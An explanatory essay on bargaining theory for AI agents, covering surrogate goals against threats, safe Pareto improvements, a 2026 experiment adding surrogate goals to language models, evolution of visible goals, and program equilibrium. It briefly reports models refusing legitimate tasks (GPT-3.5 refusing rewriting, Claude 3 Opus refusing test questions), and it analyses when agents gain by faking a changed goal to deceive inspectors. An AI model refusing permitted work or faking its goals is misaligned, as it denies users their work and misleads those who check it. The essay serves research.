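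Some threats don't need the target's cooperation. *Credible Commitments* observes that a deterrent threat can be passive, like a tripwire that one side sets up and leaves. If an agent publishes its goal in a form that anyone can easily check, a rival may learn about it from others without choosing to inspect it. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms for a related reason, which is that they are easy to understand from outside and suit destructive threats better than complicated trades.

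How agents verify promises may also affect threats. A rival that inspects an agent's whole goal before trading with it will also see any weight on punishment. A trusted third party could instead report only the parts that support promises. Leskelä hopes that such an arbitrator would follow rules against helping extortion, and compares a blackmailer to a kidnapper looking for a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. But an arbitrator that refused to verify any threat could not help peaceful agents deter attacks either. To support deterrence but not extortion, it would have to tell the two apart, which is as hard for an arbitrator as for an agent that wants to refuse blackmail.

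## Added goals that make threats less harmful

An agent that refuses all blackmail still suffers when a blackmailer misjudges it and carries out the threat. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an agent adopts to limit this damage, so that others will threaten something whose loss does no real harm. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

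Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate this kind of added goal with a business dispute. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertising against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Before any such threat, Bob can tell his agent to mind the competitor burning $100 of its own money exactly as much as it minds the competitor spending $100 on hostile advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out this threat, the competitor loses $100 but does Bob no harm.

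The paper gives no payoffs, but suppose that Bob would lose 3 and the competitor would gain 3 if Bob left the market, that the advertising would harm Bob by 10, and that the competitor would lose 1 by carrying out either threat.

| What happens | Competitor's payoff | Bob's payoff | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Agent refuses, competitor runs the advertising | −1 | −10 | −10 |
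| Agent refuses, competitor burns the money | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose also that the agent gives in 70% of the time, because it can't always tell a real threat from a bluff, and that this competitor never bluffs. The competitor expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 from either threat. Bob expects −5.1 if the competitor threatens him with advertising and −2.1 if it threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal raises Bob's expected payoff by 3 and leaves the competitor's unchanged. It doesn't protect him from extortion, since his agent still gives up the market 70% of the time.

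A competitor that loses nothing has no reason to resist the change. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, contrasts this with a commitment never to give in to threats, which might lead threateners to punish the agent to discourage such commitments. That punishment would harm what the agent originally cared about. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how strong the competitor's position is, as he would if he offered it a fixed sum to leave him alone.

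### Why the threatener has to believe it

Bob would do better still by faking the goal. His agent would then refuse every threat to burn money, and he would lose nothing at all. The competitor can work this out too. If it puts probability *p* on the goal being real, the threat to burn money is worth

1.8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2.8*p* − 1,

while the threat to advertise is still worth 1.8. The two are equal only when *p* is 1, so the slightest doubt sends the competitor back to advertising. Baumann points out that Bob is then no worse off than before, because his agent still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against it as it always did. But he is no better off either.

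Bob can allow for some doubt about the surrogate goal by making the agent a little less willing to give in to the original threat, a variant that Oesterheld and colleagues mention but didn't test. If the agent gives in to threats of advertising only 60% of the time, whether or not the surrogate goal is real, those threats are worth 1.4 to the competitor, and the competitor prefers to threaten burning when *p* is above 6/7. But a competitor that ignores the surrogate goal and threatens advertising now does more damage, raising Bob's expected loss from 5.1 to 5.8.

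An agent that changed its goal in the promise game wanted everyone to know, but Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep quiet about it, because anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. He suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask when players can be sure of such an improvement without predicting how a game will go. The players delegate the game to representatives, who by default play it as well as they can. But the players can jointly tell the representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do. These new instructions are a *safe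 Pareto improvement* if they leave every player at least as well off as the default would have, whatever result the default would have produced.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a seaway, and each country's representative can either announce a claim or send the navy. The countries agree to replace naval force with unarmed exercises, and tell their representatives to treat the exercises exactly as they would have treated naval force. If both sides hold exercises, each country loses 1 instead of 10. The table gives A's payoff first.

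| What the representatives do | With naval force | With exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A uses force or exercises, B announces | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| A announces, B uses force or exercises | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Both use force or exercises | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |

The representatives face the same choice under a different name, so they should make it the same way. Three of the four outcomes are unchanged, and the other is better for both countries. In effect, each side has adopted a surrogate goal.

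A guaranteed payment of 3 to each country would not be safe in this sense, because a country that would have got 5 would be worse off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) similarly compares receiving $5 each with playing a game of Chicken, which has the same structure as the seaway dispute. Which is better depends on how the players would have played Chicken, and the theory of safe improvements is meant to work without knowing that.

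The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The representatives must ignore any option that always does worse than another, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption is natural for an ideal agent but doubtful for a language model, which may react to the wording of a threat. Even with these assumptions, a safe improvement can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

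*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the definition of a safe improvement to any change of strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, so it doesn't have to involve anyone's goals. One such change is *renegotiation*, in which the agents' programs work out what they would have done by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for both.

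### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Making a representative's new goal credible seems to require a close view of how it decides, which nobody has of a government or a company. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for safe Pareto improvements that use only *ex post verifiable* commitments, meaning promises whose breach an observer could detect by watching what the players do. Courts or the fear of losing a reputation could enforce these promises. The players keep their own goals.

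In the full version of their example, the seaway dispute, each country can also claim the other's established waters. Neither would do this by default, because it always does better by announcing a claim to the disputed part alone. If both claimed everything, one with its navy and one by announcement, the country using its navy would get 8 and the other −1, for a total of 7, the highest available. If each country expects to win the dispute and get nearly 5, no single agreed outcome can satisfy both.

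The two countries can still improve on the default by playing a token game. They first commit to a lottery over real outcomes for each possible result of the game. Then each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. If A has written "navy" and B "announce", for instance, A gets the 8 with probability 2/3 and the −1 with probability 1/3, and B gets the other payoff each time, so A averages 5 and B averages 2.

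| What they write | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| A "navy", B "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| A "announce", B "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The token game is therefore the old game on a different scale, and by the second assumption the countries will play it in the same way and do at least as well whatever happens. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, which doesn't fit its own formula. The correct figure is −4, and the countries can achieve it with an even chance of joint announcement and naval war.)

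Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems, which rest on the same two assumptions, mostly concern how hard it is to find such improvements:

- For token games with lotteries, a computer can quickly decide whether a safe improvement exists.
- For *disarmament*, where players promise not to use certain actions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.
- If all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, and can commit jointly to act on it, a safe improvement exists whenever the default game could end in a result that is worse than necessary for everyone. The game here leaves out options that always do worse than another.
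- If a single player commits to act on its own revealed default, finding a safe improvement is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as an NP-complete problem.

These commitments look easier to trust than a change of goal, but the token game needs the other side's consent and someone to enforce it. Two governments might be able to arrange both, but a blackmailer who is breaking the law probably won't sign a contract. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal without the competitor's consent.

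### Threats that would help the original goal

Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose violation would serve the original goal. For example, Bob's agent could adopt the goal of preventing the competitor from giving $100 to Bob's favourite charity. If the competitor threatened to make the donation and then did so, Bob would be pleased.

In a similar proposal, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents visibly changes its goal so that it hates green paperclips. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which increases the total number of paperclips, the only thing its original goal counted. This would work even against an enemy that wants to do harm and isn't demanding anything.

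However, the agent now hates green paperclips, which can lead it to act against its original goal. Suppose it minds each green paperclip as much as it values two of any other colour. If an enemy tries to make 1,000 green ones, the agent will sacrifice up to 2,000 others to stop it. Judged by its original goal, the agent could lose 2,000 paperclips to avoid gaining 1,000. The hatred must also be strong enough that making green paperclips is the most effective way to hurt the agent. Otherwise, the enemy will destroy ordinary ones instead.

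Baumann calls this kind of goal "particularly brittle". He thinks it might help if the agent minded the outcome only when someone brings it about to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to tell threats from ordinary trade, which he considers quite difficult. For a plain surrogate goal, it may be enough to pick something that hardly ever happens, such as Baumann's example of the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.

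### A test with language models

Work on surrogate goals was all theory until 2026, when Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give one to language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which people checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario has an ordinary threat (the company will spread damaging rumours), a surrogate threat (it will burn the same amount of its own money) and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model advises the victim and can only recommend giving in or refusing.

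The experimenters first had to make the models' normal behaviour suitable for testing. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Their standard instructions therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones. They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

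1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user.
2. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) teaches GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure asks the model whether a text contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know in the last step that the real threat was only to burn money.
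4. The fourth method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The experimenters judged success by how closely a model's new response to the surrogate threat matched its old response to the ordinary one. If a model used to give in to the rumours 25% of the time, it should now give in to the burning 25% of the time. They sampled 20 answers per scenario, squared the difference between the two rates and averaged over scenarios, with a correction for sampling noise. On this scale, 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

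Fine-tuning matched best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the prompt did much worse. This order held for every model tested. GPT-3.5 also did better when fine-tuned on its own answers than on those of the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5 refused so many of the rewriting tasks that the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, which makes that result hard to use.

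A surrogate goal should also leave an agent's other behavior unchanged. To test this, the experimenters wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the models' choices.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, model answers at once | Poor | More than 10% |
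| Prompt, model reasons first | Poor | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most uses. The prompt also altered responses to ordinary threats. It made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4 scored about as well as before. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these tests. Overall, the experimenters favour the three-step procedure.

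The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models were fine-tuned in April 2024, and newer models might follow the simple prompt better. A more important limit is that no rival agent took part. The scenarios came with the surrogate threat already made, so the experiment tested whether a model can act as though it minds burned money, but not whether it can convince a rival that it does. Real disputes are also more complicated. If a victim could answer hostile advertising with its own campaign, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

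### Objections

A threatener may still threaten the original goal, because it is at best indifferent between the two targets, and it might threaten both at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that can grow without limit, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a larger sphere. This helps less when several people care about the same thing. If the members of a family adopt unrelated surrogate goals, a threat to kill one of them still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate puts pressure on only one person. They would need to coordinate their surrogates, and Baumann doesn't see an easy way to do that.

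Threateners also differ in ways that the agent can't see. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation. Suppose one competitor already owns advertising space, so the campaign would cost it only 0.5. Threatening Bob with advertising is worth 1.95 to this competitor and threatening to burn money is worth 1.8, so it would still threaten advertising despite the surrogate goal. For another competitor, running the advertisements would bring legal trouble that adds 8 to the cost of the campaign, for a total of 9. Threatening Bob with advertising is worth −0.6 to this competitor, so it wouldn't have threatened him before he had the surrogate goal. Now it can threaten to burn its own money, which is legal, and that threat is worth 1.8.

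The surrogate can therefore attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Bob loses an average of 5.1 from each threat of advertising and 2.1 from each threat to burn money, so if every threat moves to the surrogate, he still benefits unless threats become more than about 2.4 times as common. Baumann suggests picking a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does. He admits that this is difficult because circumstances vary over time and between threateners.

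Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that the new goal would be unstable. An agent that now cares about platinum spheres still has the same reason to protect what it cares about, so it may add a second surrogate goal to shield the first, or remove the first. Baumann answers that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goal. He adds that an agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, as some decision theories recommend, could respond to threats as if it had the surrogate goal without changing its actual goals.

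The people an agent works for may not accept the goal either. When the competitor threatens to burn $100, Bob will want to overrule his agent, which is about to give up a market worth 3 to him to prevent something that wouldn't hurt him. Without the goal, he would probably have lost the market anyway, under a threat that could have cost him 10. That is a good reason to adopt the goal beforehand, but not to honour it once the threat has arrived. If the competitor sees a 10% chance that Bob will step in, the threat to burn money is worth only 1.52 to it, so it goes back to threatening to advertise. If the agent gave in to advertising threats only 60% of the time, the competitor would still choose burning at that 10% chance, but not if it thought the chance was above 1/7.

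## How much of a goal others must be able to see

Blushing embarrasses people who lie, but it also gives others more reason to trust someone they know blushes. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) builds an economic model around this observation. People in the model develop tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive, such as returning a favour they have already received. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) explains that Frank's people can recognise each other's type well enough to pair with their own type more often than by chance. Each pair interacts only once, so a conscience has to benefit its owner without repeated dealings.

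A conscience can benefit an agent even if others recognize it imperfectly. Suppose that in the promise game Alice trusts any agent that looks honest. An honest agent she trusts gets 6, and a selfish one gets 10. If 80% of honest agents and 20% of selfish ones look honest, the honest agents average 4.8 and the selfish ones 2. If half the selfish agents learned to look honest, selfish agents would average 5 and do better than honest ones.

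*Observability* is the probability that one agent correctly reads another's true goal. It matters because a visible goal has both what *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) calls a direct effect, in which the agent gives up some of its own payoff, and an indirect effect, in which others treat it differently. In the promise game, the agent loses 4 by paying the reward whether or not Alice saw its goal, but winning her trust may depend on her seeing it.

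### The promise game with partial observability

Suppose Alice reads the agent's goal with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing about it. She plays Nice if she reads a changed goal and Mean if she reads a selfish one. The agent's best choice then depends on how she treats agents whose goals she can't read.

| Alice's treatment of unread agents | Changed agent gets | Selfish agent gets | Changing pays when |
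|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts them | 6 | 10(1 − *p*) | *p* is above 0.4 |
| Distrusts them | 6*p* | 0 | *p* is above 0 |

The 0.4 threshold is the 4 a trusted agent gains by cheating divided by the 10 a successful cheat gets. If keeping the reward were worth 60 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 0.9, so larger temptations require much better inspection.

When *p* is below 0.4, an agent gains by changing its goal only if Alice distrusts agents she can't read. In a large population where agents move towards whichever goal is earning more, the share that has changed settles at one third. If the share is higher, Alice gains by trusting unread agents, so selfish agents do better and the share falls. If it is lower, she distrusts unread agents, so changed agents do better and the share rises. At one third, Alice does equally well whether she trusts or distrusts an unread agent.

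For the population to stay there, both kinds of agent must earn the same. If Alice trusts unread agents with probability *t*, this requires

6*p* + 6(1 − *p*)*t* = 10(1 − *p*)*t*, which means *t* = 1.5*p*/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.2, she trusts 37.5% of the agents she can't read, and both kinds of agent average 3.

More generally, the agents' average is 15*p* until *p* reaches 0.4, then stays at 6 because every agent changes. Alice's average is 4*p*/3 below this threshold, since she gains only from the changed agents she can read, and 4 above it. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore increases her average from 0.4 to 4, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 has no further effect on it.

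This calculation lets the agent choose between only two goals. Suppose it could also adopt a goal of paying at random 40% of the time. If Alice sees this goal, she expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 from playing Nice, so she still plays Nice. The agent then averages 8.4, compared with 6 for an agent that always pays. So even when others can see an agent's goal perfectly, the agent may be only just trustworthy enough to deal with. Alice could insist on an agent that always pays, but only if she can commit to refusing deals that would gain her a little.

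Partial observability works differently for punitive weights. In the threat game, a rival leaves unread agents alone only if more than 5/12 of them would retaliate. If rivals attack unread agents, an agent that adopts the weight expects −9(1 − *p*) instead of −6, so adopting it helps only when *p* is above 1/3. If rivals leave unread agents alone, an agent with the weight gets 0 and one without it gets −6*p*, so the weight helps at any *p* above 0. Below 1/3, the population can therefore get stuck with either no agents willing to retaliate or all of them willing. Unlike in the promise game, it doesn't settle at a mixture, because agents lose nothing by maintaining a threat that works, and so selfish agents gain no advantage over vengeful ones by going unread.

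### Which goals survive when everyone can see them

Economists study this question with the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In these models, people act on their preferences, their actions determine their material payoffs, and preferences that bring higher payoffs spread through inheritance or imitation. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) reports that evolution favours pure self-interest in a large, well-mixed population whose members can't see each other's preferences, but that pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games when everyone can see them.

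*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, allows every possible utility function over the outcomes of a game, whereas many papers in this field studied a few kinds of preference, such as altruism, spite or reciprocity. In the model, members of a very large population play a symmetric game in random pairs. Each player sees the other's preferences with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. Players do the best they can by their own preferences, given what they expect from the other player, but only material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

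A population is *stable* in this model if no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences, can earn more than the existing members. Dekel and colleagues proved that when *p* is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players couldn't all earn more by all using some other strategy. They also proved that when *p* is 0, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the material game, and that every strict equilibrium (one where any player would lower its payoff by changing only its own action) is stable.

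The prisoner's dilemma shows why visible goals favour efficiency. Suppose everyone is selfish, so everyone defects and earns 1. Then a few newcomers arrive who, like the loyal agent described earlier, lose 3 points whenever they defect against a cooperator. They defect against selfish players and earn 1, but when two of them meet, they see each other's goals, cooperate and earn 3. They do better than the selfish players, so they spread. Economists call this a *secret handshake*, a term from Arthur Robson's 1990 work. The handshake here is the goal itself, so it fails when nobody can see goals.

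Newcomers who put an unconditional weight of 0.8 on each partner's welfare would fail in the same population, because the selfish players would exploit them. So altruism alone doesn't make a goal spread, and neither does spite. A goal spreads if it leads its holders to an efficient outcome with each other and protects them from everyone else, which can involve punishment. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) proves that a cooperative population is stable when its members punish anyone whose goal might lead them not to cooperate.

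The efficiency theorem has limits even when everyone sees everything. Heller and Mohlin describe work by Herold and Kuzmics in which a player's preferences can also depend on the other player's preferences. Almost any outcome can then be stable, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on a custom with an average payoff only slightly above 1, because its members punish anyone whose goal doesn't support the custom. An AI agent's goal could easily refer to other agents' goals in this way.

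Dekel and colleagues also assume a single population, but the promise game has two distinct roles. Tu and Juang (2018) extend the model to cases like this in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*.

### Rare clear readings and frequent vague ones

Dekel and colleagues found that their main conclusions mostly hold when *p*, the chance that a player sees the other's goal, is slightly above 0 or slightly below 1. The exception is that a very small positive *p* can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium.

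Consider a coordination game in which each player chooses A or B.

| Player's choice | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |

Each player does best to match the other. If everyone plays B they earn 2, and a player who switches to A alone gets 1, so B is a strict equilibrium even though everyone would earn 5 by playing A. Now suppose a few newcomers play A when they recognise another newcomer and B otherwise. If the partner has failed to recognise them and plays B, they lose 1 but the partner gains 2. Since each newcomer is as likely to receive this help as to give it, they average

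5*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p* + 2*p*²

when they meet each other, and 2 when they meet anyone else. At *p* = 0.1 they average 2.12 with each other, and they have an advantage at any *p* above 0.

This result depends on the payoffs. If matching on A gave each player 2, matching on B gave each 1 and failing to match gave nothing, these newcomers would need *p* to be above 2/3, because if only one of them tried to cooperate, both would get nothing.

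How much others must see also depends on how accurate the signal is. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, players see each other's preferences only with probability *p*, but what they see is always right. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) proves that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable again, however often players receive it. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population, and a signal meant to identify them appears for 55% of newcomers and 45% of everyone else. Only about 1.2% of the players who trigger the signal are newcomers, so a newcomer that plays A whenever it sees the signal will almost always be helping a player who isn't a newcomer and lowering its own payoff. Frequent but vague evidence of an agent's goal may therefore be less useful than an occasional accurate observation.

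Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is more fragile than efficient play in a coordination game, because cooperating isn't an equilibrium of the material game. Heller and Mohlin show that games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable population when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. A likely reason is that cooperators who can't always read their partners have to tolerate some risk of betrayal, and newcomers can exploit this by betraying them just rarely enough. Cooperation need not disappear, since the population may keep changing instead of settling. Heller and Mohlin suggest that a less demanding idea of stability, or a model that follows the changes over time, would suit such cases better.

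### When agents can also learn to deceive

These calculations take *p* as given, but agents that benefit from trust have a reason to fake the goals that earn it. In Heller and Mohlin's model, preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive. Each player has a level of sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from its payoff. A more sophisticated player has some chance of seeing its partner's preferences and choosing what the partner believes about its intentions. If the deception fails, or if both players are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences.

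Their main theorem compares a player's gain from departing from the efficient outcome with the *effective cost of deception*. This is the cost of the ability divided by the chance that it works against an unsophisticated player, at the level where this ratio is lowest. In most games where players have a way to punish, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain is no larger than this cost. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If the ability costs 1 and works 40% of the time, the effective cost is 2.5, so cooperation is stable. If it works 60% of the time, the effective cost falls to about 1.67 and cooperation is no longer stable.

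When cooperation is stable, nobody spends resources on the ability to deceive. Most games in which cooperation isn't stable have no stable population at all. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that a population playing one of these games would cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when deceivers and the deceived coexist and cooperation breaks down.

Deception can also use up everything there is to gain. In one example, players play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A special ability subtracts 1 from its owner's score but lets them beat anyone without it. If 99% of the players have it, they nearly always meet each other and draw, so they average −0.99 after the subtraction. The 1% without it nearly always lose, and also average −0.99. Everyone would be better off if nobody had the ability, but no player gains by giving it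 up alone.

The theorem assumes that deceivers know whether their deception has worked before they act, so they can cooperate if it has failed. This assumption matters in the promise game. Suppose faking a changed goal lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and fools Alice half the time. If Alice plays Mean whenever she catches a fake, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from faking, less than the 6 it would get by really changing. But if she lets a caught agent really change its goal and try again, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7, so it should try faking first. With a second chance, faking first is better for the agent whenever the payoff it gives up to fake, divided by the chance of success, is below 4. Alice can discourage faking by refusing to deal with agents that have tried it, but if an agent she has caught then really changes, she would gain 4 by forgiving it.

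### When agents choose their partners

Alice may also be able to choose which agent to deal with. If a third of agents have changed and she can read a fifth of them, any one agent has a 1/15 chance of being both changed and readable. If she can inspect ten agents, she has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that is both. Comparing agents therefore makes up for some of what she can't see, and it gives honest agents a reason to make themselves easier to read.

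Wang and Wu model a large population whose members choose partners and agree with them on how to play. A match lasts only if no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Wang and Wu find that two natural kinds of preference can fail even when everyone sees everyone's type. Selfish people may end up playing inefficiently. People who care only about the total payoff play efficiently, but they may accept a poor share of that total, because they are as happy to get 1 as 5 from a joint project worth 10.

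Caring only about the total payoff amounts to a cooperative weight of 1. Wang and Wu add that no mixture of selfishness and concern for the total succeeds in every game. An agent that maximises its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's has such a mixture when *w* is between 0 and 1, so every weight in that range puts the agent at a disadvantage in some game. The problem with fixed weights in the prisoner's dilemma remains even when agents can choose their partners.

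Two other kinds of preference do succeed when types are visible. *Morally constrained selfish* people insist on efficient play and, among efficient arrangements, prefer the one that gives them the most. *Parochial efficient* people care only about their dealings with their own type, where they maximise the total payoff.

Only parochial efficiency keeps its advantage when people can't see each other's types and must choose partners by public labels that may be uninformative. A morally constrained selfish person who proposes a better arrangement to a stranger risks attracting someone who will behave badly. A parochial person places no value on dealing with other types, so they have less to lose by leaving a bad match. The population therefore sorts itself by label, and parochial people then earn at least as much on average as any competing type.

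So visible goals aren't always necessary for cooperation, but without them, cooperation may be limited to members of the same group. The result also assumes that people can form new partnerships without friction and have correct beliefs about how many people of each type carry each label. AI agents that used a developer's name as a label might not satisfy these assumptions well.

### From evolved preferences to deliberate changes of goal

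Evolution favors preferences that bring high material payoffs, and an agent considering a change of goal judges the new goal by how well it would serve the original one. Much of the arithmetic is the same if the original goal replaces the material payoff. The 0.4 threshold in the promise game holds whether the agent works it out in advance or selfish agents gradually lose business. Selection could also happen among AI agents that never think about their goals, because operators can copy the instructions of whichever agents earn most. Heller and Mohlin's model allows for both this kind of imitation and biological inheritance.

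The secret handshake carries over less well from evolution to agents that choose their goals. A single loyal agent among selfish ones earns 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, the same as before, and gains only when it meets others like itself. In evolution, a second loyal agent can eventually appear by chance, but an agent that changes its goal deliberately needs to expect others to do the same. However, agents that can communicate could arrange to change together, which evolving organisms can't do.

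The efficiency theorem also assumes a common measure of success for all players. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser have no such measure, so the theorem doesn't determine which compromise between them would last.

The usual models also leave out some agents that a developer could build. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that these models assume players always choose the best response given their preferences and beliefs. This excludes an agent that commits to an action whatever it believes about the other player. If the paper's model allows such agents, caring about others is no longer the only stable strategy.

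Evolved signals may be harder to fake than designed ones. People can't easily control a blush, for example. But Robson and Larry Samuelson, quoted by Heller and Mohlin, warn that even such signals evolve and that animals often mimic them. An AI agent or its developer may control almost everything that outsiders see of the agent's goal. The value of *p* then depends on whether outsiders can examine something the agent can't fake.

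## How one agent could check another's goals

Alice could try to learn an agent's goal from its source code, its neural network or its written reasoning, or she could rely on someone who has examined these for her. Some of this evidence bears on what the agent wants, but some of it only identifies the system.

Leskelä suggests three tests for any method of making commitments credible. The method should work for many kinds of promise, it shouldn't require the agent to have a particular design, and it should require few resources relative to the value of the deals it makes possible. She doubts that any method she considers passes all three.

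### Reading the other agent's code

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent earns 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 5 from exploiting a cooperator. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a commitment by only one agent will not lead both to cooperate. Each agent needs a commitment that depends on the other's.

Agents can make such commitments if they act through programs that read each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. One such program is very short:

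```
if other_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, both earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so this pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a stable outcome among players whose programs can read each other's code. The players can cooperate this way without a court or a second round. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

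Exact matching is fragile. If one developer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match, and both players earn 1 although their programs follow the same rule. More robust programs examine how the other program behaves:

- **Proof.** A program can search for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs might seem stuck, each waiting for the other, but Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that a theorem of mathematical logic lets them find the proofs and cooperate, even if their code differs.
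- **Simulation.** A program can run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's version cooperates outright with a small probability. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. It ends in cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. A player who always defects against this program earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, well below 3.
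- **Similarity.** Players who can't see each other's full code can cooperate if they observe that they are similar enough.

All of these methods depend on the code controlling what the agent does. Two robots could exchange cooperative programs and then choose which buttons to press regardless of what the programs output. Alice would have to check both the program and whether it determines the action.

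### Language models that read and write strategies

Until recently, most work on program equilibrium was theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can take part in such games. They first tested how well models read code, using 239 Python programs from a public library that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to find the correct answers. They also tested versions with the comments removed and the names replaced, so that models couldn't rely on informative names.

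| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

If a model is right 88% of the time about both cooperative and uncooperative programs, its verdict that a program is cooperative should raise Alice's belief that it is cooperative from 0.3 to about 0.76, well above what she needs in the promise game. But her task is harder than this test, because the library's programs were not disguised to fool a reader, and the test would count a program as cooperative even if it defected from the eleventh round on.

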